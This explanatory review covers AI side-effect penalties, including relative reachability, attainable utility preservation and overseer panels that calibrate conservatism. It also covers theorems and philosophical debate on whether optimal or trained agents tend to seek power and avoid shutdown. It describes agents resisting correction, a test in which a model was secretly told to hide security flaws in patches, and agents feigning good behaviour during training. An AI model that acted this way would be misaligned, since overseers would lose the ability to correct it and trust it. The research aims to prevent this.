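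One could penalise the agent by 1 − Reach(s → b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This unreachability measure reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Even after the push to the right, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both moves therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter path.

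Relative reachability looks at all states instead of only the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1 / |S|) · Σ over x of max( Reach(b → x) − Reach(s → x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. For each state x, the formula takes the amount by which x has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, and counts zero if it has become easier. The penalty is the average of these losses. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so the corner now costs more than the push to the right.

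Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking the first vase, it can reach only two, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 2/4. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4.

The penalty therefore grows with the damage, but the increases quickly shrink. If each vase is either intact or broken and nothing else varies, breaking the first vase rules out half of all states, the second another quarter and the third another eighth. After breaking ten vases, the agent can no longer reach 99.9 percent of the states, and breaking ninety more adds less than 0.1 percent to the penalty. This happens because every state has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people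 value them and learning the weights from human feedback.

### Goals instead of states

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, each of which is a reward function. Turner and colleagues picture a designer who repeatedly specifies a reward, lets the agent act on it, notices a mistake and corrects the reward. The agent needs to still be able to do well once it has the correct goal. Nobody knows that goal yet, but an action that makes many goals harder to achieve will probably make the correct one harder too. Breaking factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce any kind of widget.

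For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent's total reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The penalty is divided by the total auxiliary reward the agent could achieve by doing nothing now, so the units of those rewards cancel.

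Suppose the agent on the shared drive has three auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Deleting a folder would reduce the first from 10 to 5, so the penalty is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. Giving itself administrator rights would leave the first unchanged but raise the others to 9 and 6, which is also a total change of 5 and gives the same penalty. If only losses counted, as in relative reachability, there would be no penalty for taking administrator rights.

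Turner and colleagues count gains in ability mainly because an agent that prevents its own shutdown can do more than it could if it were switched off. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also stop the agent from making improvements that people want.

Both penalties are value-difference measures, which have the general form

d(s; b) = Σ over x of wₓ · f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) )

In relative reachability, x runs over states, Vₓ is the reachability of state x, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. In AUP, x runs over auxiliary goals, Vₓ is the attainable utility for goal x, and f is the absolute value. The weights wₓ turn the sum into an average. A designer can combine these parts freely, for example by counting gains in reachability. If each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state once, the attainable utilities are the reachabilities.

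The fading described above can disappear when the penalty is based on goals instead of states. With a hundred vases and a hundred goals that each require a different vase to be intact, every breakage adds the same amount to the penalty. However, the designer has to supply those goals.

### Gridworld results from 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired one.

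In the Box gridworld, agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty scored 0, while agents with relative reachability or the attainable utility measure scored close to 1 with any baseline. Sushi and Vase test whether a penalty does harm, since agents without one already scored 0.8 and 0.98. In Sushi, agents with either measure and the starting-state baseline took the sushi away and scored 0. In Vase, the agent with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt and also scored 0, because getting from an intact vase to a broken one takes extra steps, which discounting treats as a loss. An agent whose penalty had no discounting and counted only losses left the vase alone, because lifting it off the belt had not made any state unreachable. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three gridworlds.

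These scores are the highest each penalty design achieved across eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300. The researchers chose the best value for each penalty using a measure of true performance that was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. One was an off-switch test. In the other four, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing human, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or block a pallet on its way to a human. They gave AUP 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The AUP agent avoided the side effect in all four. Relative reachability failed the vase test, where it used the inaction baseline and discounting. AUP also failed that test with the inaction baseline, and it blocked the pallet with the starting state as its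 baseline. A version of AUP that counted only losses passed all four.

In these four tests, the results depended on the baseline, not on whether the penalty used goals or states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. They claimed two other advantages for AUP. It needs one value function per auxiliary goal, whereas exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million pairs in a world with a thousand states. AUP also passed the crate test with as few as five random goals. If the values of different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random draws to find a goal that happened to protect the crate.

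### One auxiliary goal in the Game of Life

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, an environment with billions of states, whereas the earlier gridworlds had dozens. SafeLife is a test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent walks around the grid and earns points for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells earn nothing and are easy to disturb. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

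At this size, the agent could not have learned from rewards that assigned a random number to every state, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal of a different kind. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could attain, followed by 3.9 million steps learning the task with the AUP penalty as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The goal was random in the sense that nobody chose it to protect green cells.

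The table compares the AUP agent with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

| SafeLife task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

One auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects in all four tasks, although only modestly in the second. An agent with a cruder penalty on any change to the grid disturbed green cells less in three of the tasks but usually earned less reward. In the fourth, where the grid also changes by itself, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

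Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. If AUP works because it protects many goals at once, more auxiliary goals should help, as they had in the small gridworlds. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Using a plain random combination of the pixels as the auxiliary reward did little to reduce side effects in three of the tasks, although it cut them by about half in the fourth, so the compression step probably mattered. Turner and colleagues tested these agents in the same environments they had trained them in. In a separate experiment with a new environment for every episode, the AUP agents still caused fewer side effects than the agent without a penalty.

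The theory explains why AUP left the agent free to move crates. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the attainable utilities of those states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ), for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. With the SafeLife discount factor of 0.97 and k = 3, the limit is about 2.9. For an irreversible change, the difference can reach 33.

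### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues thought their earlier penalty and AUP both lacked a proper justification, and in 2020 they tried to derive one. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore gave the agent extra reward for how well it could do a possible next task. Each task is to reach one goal state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a task that takes the agent n steps has value γⁿ.

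In this simple form, the extra reward causes interference, because the agent gains by stopping anything that would make future tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states, where the first permanently turns into the second unless the agent prevents it. The agent prevents it unless the designer considers tasks in the second state at least 1 / (1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first, which is 100 times as likely at γ = 0.99.

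The proposed solution is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far and now attempts the same future task. The real agent collects the reward only once both have finished the task. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle agent needs m, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger number. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent needs two steps. A real agent that needs four steps gets 0.66, and one that needs two gets 0.81. A real agent that needs only one step also gets 0.81, so it gains nothing by making future tasks easier than they would have been by default.

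In a deterministic world, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline that runs from the start. The relative reachability penalty for each state is γᵐ minus the value of the future task, and the agent can't affect γᵐ. Krakovna and colleagues also proved that in such a world, an agent with no other task can't do better than follow the baseline policy, so it has no reason to interfere. The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events.

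They tested the idea in Sushi and Box, in a gridworld with a vase on the shortest path, and in a puzzle where the agent collects two coins and can reach them faster by pushing two boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode, with exactly computed values.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
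| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start fails in the last two because the tasks require irreversible moves. Once the agent has lost that reward, it has no reason to avoid other irreversible moves. Unlike in the 2018 experiments, the researchers set the strength of the extra reward without looking at side effects. They used the largest value at which the agent still completed its task, which a designer could do in practice.

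With a third coin and box, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximation using small neural networks still worked but left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. In Box, where the exact method had left none, the approximation left 0.22 per episode.

### What the designer still has to choose

Impact measures were meant to spare the designer from listing everything an agent must not do. Lindner and colleagues argue that the designer still has to make value judgements when choosing the auxiliary goals and penalty weight. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had already addressed part of this problem in 2017. Every action rearranges vast numbers of atoms, so they proposed describing the world by billions of coarser features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalising changes in those.

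Naiff and Goel (2023) show in *Low-impact agency* that even coarse features can mislead. Suppose an AI's actions push the Earth slightly off balance, and over a billion years this shifts the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace so much less mass that it would be trivial by that measure. Somebody has to specify that people matter more than orbits. An average over all states has the same weakness, because most states of a detailed world differ in ways nobody cares about.

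The success of random goals is the best reply to this objection. Turner and colleagues told their agents nothing about crates or green cells, and the agents mostly left them alone. But the designer of the small gridworlds had already reduced the world to a few squares, a crate and a human, so almost any random goal involved something that mattered. SafeLife is a harder test, and the outcome there depended on how the researchers constructed the goal. Turner and colleagues also suggested that in larger environments, an agent could first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then keep these skills as its auxiliary goals. That takes less work than listing every possible accident, but the designer still decides which skills to include.

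Any impact penalty can also favour the wrong side effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would have produced a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one lets the toxic waste through. AUP could improve on mass, which is a crude measure, if its auxiliary goals include some that toxic waste would spoil more than oxygen would, such as fishing in the river downstream. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP can separate good effects from bad ones like this, but the designer then has to get those goals right, which is the original problem.

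An impact penalty can also discourage good side effects. For example, it would discourage the plant's AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if the AI found a free way to do it. Counting only losses helps when an improvement leaves every earlier state reachable. It doesn't help with improvements such as eradicating a disease, because that makes every state with the disease unreachable, and relative reachability counts those states like any others.

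The weight λ is difficult to set even when the goals are good. Turner and colleagues recommended starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the range of values that are both safe and useful may be narrow, as Armstrong and Levinstein had warned. They added that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may jump from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. In SafeLife, the standard setting of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the agent noticeably more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

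The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where any action changes the weather a few weeks later. An agent that predicts such changes incurs a large penalty for every move. If the designer lowers λ to let it act, the penalty for causing a hurricane falls as well. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, instead of two exact histories, so that random variation averages out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned this into a working method. They also suggested using a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person, so the designer would no longer have to rely on λ to resolve every conflict between the task and its side effects.

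### A weight that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) revisit the weight λ for language-model agents and identify three limits of AUP. AUP requires the optimal value function for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

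Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the value functions with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default. Each action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the overseer's scores for that action and for the default. The agent takes the action for which usefulness minus λ times the penalty is highest. If an action is 6 points more useful than the default and its penalty is 3, the agent switches to the default once λ exceeds 2.

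After each action, the method updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action turned out to be a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user is willing to accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, the average loss is at most α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n, where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is the weight at which the agent always picks the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 2, the average loss after 300 actions is at most about 7.6 percent. The proof works for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but it requires that the default never causes a violation and that the overseers give every other action at least a slightly different score.

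The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and in about half of the cases the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch, and the patch with the least effort was the default. Always choosing the default solved 12.0 percent of the problems and never deployed a flaw. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 percent and deployed a flaw in 55.0 percent of cases. With α at 0.05, the method solved 14.3 percent and deployed a flaw in 5.0 percent, which matched the target. With α at 0.25, it solved 19.7 percent and deployed a flaw in 21.0 percent.

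The method controls the violation rate impressively, but the overseers seem to have added little. Choosing the most thorough patch at random in one case out of eleven, and the default otherwise, would also give an expected flaw rate of 5 percent and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. That is two or three fewer problems out of 300 than the method's 14.3 percent. However, random choice would require knowing the 55 percent figure in advance, whereas the method adjusts as it goes. When flaws suddenly became four times as common in a further test, the violation rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

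The method gave a better trade-off in a text-based adventure game with moral choices. An agent without oversight had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and earned a reward of 54.0. With α at 0.15, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward was 55.5. The difference in reward was well within the variation between runs.

Overman and Bayati keep AUP's formula but replace its auxiliary value functions with overseers' scores. An auxiliary value function measures what the agent could still achieve after an action, whereas an overseer's score can measure anything, such as whether a patch fits the style of the surrounding code. The penalty therefore preserves options only if the overseers look for lost options. It still counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers consider safer than the default is penalized as much as one they consider more dangerous by the same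 amount.

The method also depends on violations being reported after they happen, because only a violation raises λ. The paper shows that the guarantee weakens only slightly if the reports are somewhat noisy or late, but acknowledges that reliable reports are rare in many real settings. It also says that a method for controlling a long-run average is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with checks on individual actions. For example, an agent that deletes a company's only backup once in a thousand actions would easily meet a 5 percent target.

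## What do the theorems about optimal agents and options prove?

An impact measure makes an agent keep options open by penalising it for changing them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that for agents without such a penalty, in many environments, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep its own options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown.

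The final version of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" appeared in 2021 and addressed an old dispute. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence. Critics suspected that this worry came from imagining machines with human instincts. The theorems assume a goal and an environment with a certain structure, but no human instincts.

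### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions R drawn at random from some distribution, and V*(s, γ) is the attainable utility of state s for the goal R, as in AUP. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ / (1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns the total back into a reward per step. Without this factor, the average would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

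Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If a state leads to only one permanent outcome, the agent receives that outcome's reward r at every later step, for a discounted total of r · γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ) / γ leaves r, so POWER is the average of r, which is 1/2. If the state leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes, the agent picks the one with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the largest of three random draws, which is 3/4.

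With n permanent outcomes to choose from, POWER is n / (n + 1). A second outcome adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12 and a tenth adds less than 0.01, so an agent with many options loses little POWER when it loses one of them. Reversible moves also barely change POWER, just as they barely change attainable utility.

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure that involves no goals. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary and give an example in which a state's empowerment keeps alternating as that number grows.

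POWER can overstate an agent's power because it assumes the agent follows the best possible policy for every goal. By this standard, a person has the power to win the lottery because some ticket would win, even if they have no way of knowing which one. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses only the policies an agent knows how to find. Under that definition, an agent can gain power by learning about its environment as well as by moving through it.

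### Counting goals by relabelling

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Keeping options open is therefore not best for every distribution, so Turner and colleagues make a claim about most distributions instead.

The theorems define "most" using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the collection of reward functions produced by assigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. X is at least as large as Y for most reward functions, written X ≥most Y, if every orbit has at least as many members for which X is larger as members for which Y is larger. Leaving ties aside, this means X is larger for at least half of each orbit.

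Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest reward in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so most of the assignments favour going right.

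The theorems also need a definition of "more options". Each policy gives a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of all such lists that the agent can bring about from s. It contains a copy of F(s′) if one can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every list in F(s′) becomes a list in F(s). With this definition, the two main results are:

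- States with more options tend to have more POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
- Actions that keep more options tend to be optimal. If the lists available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

Both hold for every γ from 0 to 1. P is the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from a given distribution, and relabelling then applies to the whole distribution. If the reward function is known, P is 1 or 0.

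The second result also requires that the agent can reach the states behind a and a′ only by taking those actions now. Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that seeking POWER can otherwise be a detour. In their example, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. Every permanent outcome available after going north-east is also available after going north. But with uniformly random rewards, north-east is optimal twice as often, because going north takes longer for most goals. An action that leads to more POWER is therefore not always optimal for more goals, and the theorems connect the two only in environments with the right structure.

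### Left, right or shutdown

In the paper's main example, an agent starts in a hallway and can go left, go right or shut down permanently. Each side has a room with an entrance, an upper square and a lower square, and the agent cannot return to the hallway. In the right room, it can stay on either square or move back and forth between them. The left room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay on the upper square. Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not the other way round.

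Suppose only the lower left square gives a reward, of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. Going left is worth 0.9² / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1, and going right is worth 0. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms, entrance for entrance and square for square, moves the reward to the lower right square and makes going right worth 8.1.

The same swap turns every reward function that makes going left better into one that makes going right better. After the swap, the agent can copy on the right whatever it used to do on the left, so going right is now worth at least as much as going left was. Going left is now worth no more than going right was, because the agent could already have copied on the right anything it can now do on the left. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every orbit has at least as many reward functions that make going right better as make going left better.

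The swap does not work in reverse, because some reward functions favour going right both before and after it. Suppose the upper right square earns 1, the lower left square earns 0.7, and the other squares earn nothing. Going right is worth 8.1 and going left is worth 5.67. After the swap, the upper left square earns 1 and the lower right square earns 0.7. Going right is now worth 5.67 and going left is worth about 4.26, because the agent can stand on the upper left square only every other step.

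Shutdown needs a separate argument because the agent can shut down in one step but needs two to reach a square where it can stay, so no route through a room exactly copies immediate shutdown. Turner and colleagues consider the limiting case in which γ is 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step and only its final destination affects that average. They prove that, for any given state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions lead it to end up elsewhere. Shutdown is one such state, and entering it rules out all the others. If rewards are uniformly random, shutdown is the best place to end up about 24 percent of the time in this example. Staying alive has a much larger advantage in Pac-Man, where it leads to thousands of possible endings.

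This last result concerns only where an agent ends up. A robot will tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, for example, but it may well pass through. It avoids shutdown entirely because it could never leave that state.

Turner and colleagues also suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, since breaking it removes options. This is a tendency across relabelled goals, and it gives no protection against the particular goal a designer writes down. The robot rewarded only for moving a box, for example, has a goal for which the vase makes no difference, so the tendency does not make impact measures unnecessary.

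### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorems assume a finite environment in which the agent always sees the full state, knows how its actions will turn out on average, and follows an optimal policy. The options available after one action must also exactly match those available after another, which irregular chance events can prevent. Counting members of an orbit gives every relabelling the same weight, although designers usually try to specify a good goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged these limits and wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they expected the main conclusions to hold for less idealised agents.

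Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. Let θ be the adjustable settings of a decision procedure, such as its reward function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set A. They call a procedure retargetable from A to B if relabelling can redirect it. More exactly, there must be n relabellings that each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and all the resulting settings must be different. In that case

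f(B | θ) ≥ⁿmost f(A | θ)

which means that every orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. For a reward-maximising Pac-Man, n is 2. The condition also covers an agent that picks an outcome at random and a simple learner that tries several actions and then repeats the best one. It excludes an agent that goes left whatever its settings are.

The prediction depends heavily on whether one relabels moves or the situations they lead to. Suppose that in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character has five possible moves and dies unless its first is down a ladder. If the agent's settings reward particular moves, at least four times as many relabellings favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. If the settings reward the situations the character ends up in, most relabellings favour the ladder, because a living character can get into many more situations.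 Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent rewarded for particular moves less worrying but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that training methods become more retargetable as they improve. Suppose an agent's only reward is for standing at the start of a game. Any reasonable method will teach it to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, a weak method still produces an agent that stays at the start, because the agent never reaches the reward during training. A strong method produces an agent that finishes the game. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power in the real world. This part of the paper is an argument about how capabilities will develop, not a theorem.

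Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for how training narrows down an agent's possible goals. They assume that the agent learns some goal and consider every goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically until someone moves the coin. Training does not constrain the rewards in states the agent has never visited, so one can reassign them freely.

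Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it could shut down, and its goal favours doing so. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward of another new state that the agent can keep returning to, the agent prefers to stay on, because it can now collect the original shutdown reward many times instead of once. If there are n suitable states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n / (n + 1) of the goals that fit its training, which is 90 percent if n is 9. At γ = 0.9, a state is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps and stay there.

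This result also depends on strong assumptions. All goals consistent with the agent's training must be equally likely, and the agent must be unable to return to any state it visited in training. Rewards must never be negative, because shutdown might be the best choice for an agent that expected only losses. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications and call for work on how likely they are to hold.

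Turner has become more cautious. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agent goals conflict with human ones. But in a footnote to the retargetability paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely for whatever goal a trained agent has. Reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. A later footnote to the original paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, gives chess with a reward for winning as an example where the reward roughly describes the agent's goal, and adds that elsewhere it may not.

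Turner has since gone further, calling it a mistake to think in terms of optimal policies. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as statements about the goals an agent represents internally and uses to plan. The theorems don't address whether a trained system has such goals, or which ones.

### Thorstad's three objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems do not support the fears people attach to them. For power-seeking to be an existential threat, many agents would have to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Agents might find power useful without pursuing it that far. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule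 of law.

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues shift from this premise to a different one. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it already wanted to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that agents will want to disempower anyone. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent might even lose some options by disempowering people.

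Turner and colleagues presented the step from keeping options open to taking resources from others as a conjecture, and Thorstad is right that they say little to support it. But shutdown avoidance matters even if no catastrophe follows, because designers who correct a reward function whenever they notice a mistake need an agent that lets them. The proofs do not require a terrible goal, so an agent with a slightly wrong one may also do better by staying on and preventing the correction.

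The second objection is a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would lead the agent there. If Dreamland had 100 states in the left-right example and rewards were uniformly random, a patient agent would find its best outcome there more than 96 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for ordinary shutdown.

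Thorstad sees two possible responses. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

The second response seems right, and it weakens the theorems without making them useless. The relevant number is how many outcomes the agent's goals distinguish, and a modeller cannot increase it by redrawing the diagram. Many goals that people might give an agent distinguish between states of the outside world, such as which goods a factory has made or which patients have recovered, and few distinguish between numbers of imaginary sheep. An agent with goals of the first kind usually has more to gain by staying on. However, this conclusion depends on knowing something about the agent's goals, which the relabelling argument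 was supposed to work without.

Thorstad calls his third objection the motivational inertness of relabelling. In the left-right example, an agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other state at most 2 will shut down. Most relabellings of its rewards would make it stay on, but the agent follows its actual goal. The relabellings matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

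He compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same could be true of an AI that has learned from a broad range of human writing. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

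Krakovna and Kramar's paper contains a partial reply. Their relabellings leave the rewards in familiar states unchanged and vary only those in states that training did not test, so they are not arbitrary. In their model, the agent could have ended up with any of the resulting goals. But they assume that these goals are equally likely, which Thorstad denies. If training teaches an agent a general lesson, such as not to harm people, it may carry over to states the agent has never seen.

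Training could also reinforce harmful goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent with such goals could behave well during training because it expects a penalty for misbehaving. The rewards it earned would then reinforce those goals. This agent would also give sensible answers about cancer research, so the exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a system would do if it could gain power. Deciding between these views requires evidence about how training shapes goals, which counting relabellings cannot provide.

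### How much power is within reach

Another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He finds some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but doubts that it often helps predict what they will do. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. At each point, its options are the lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's goal is random, and no outcome is more likely than another to receive a high value.

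If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another branch offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger branch than the smaller one. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there. Survival usually fits this description, since a surviving agent can normally produce the same outcomes as its destruction would by doing nothing. So does free information, since the agent, like the economists' planner, can always ignore it.

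The prediction can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other branch lets it choose one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 prefers the first branch, where its expected value is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second branch, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

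The branch a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether easily satisfied or demanding agents are more common. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and reliably predict which of the two a random agent will prefer. POWER avoids this problem only because the modeller must first choose a distribution of goals.

The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it will therefore be inclined to try, unless its prospects are already excellent or trying would set back its goals too much. In a world where many agents keep one another in check, as people mostly do now, seeking power is risky and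 often means giving up other good things. Tarsney thinks his results are much less informative about how agents would behave in such a world.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, so Thorstad's third objection also applies to his results. But he notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

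### Shutdown tests on language models

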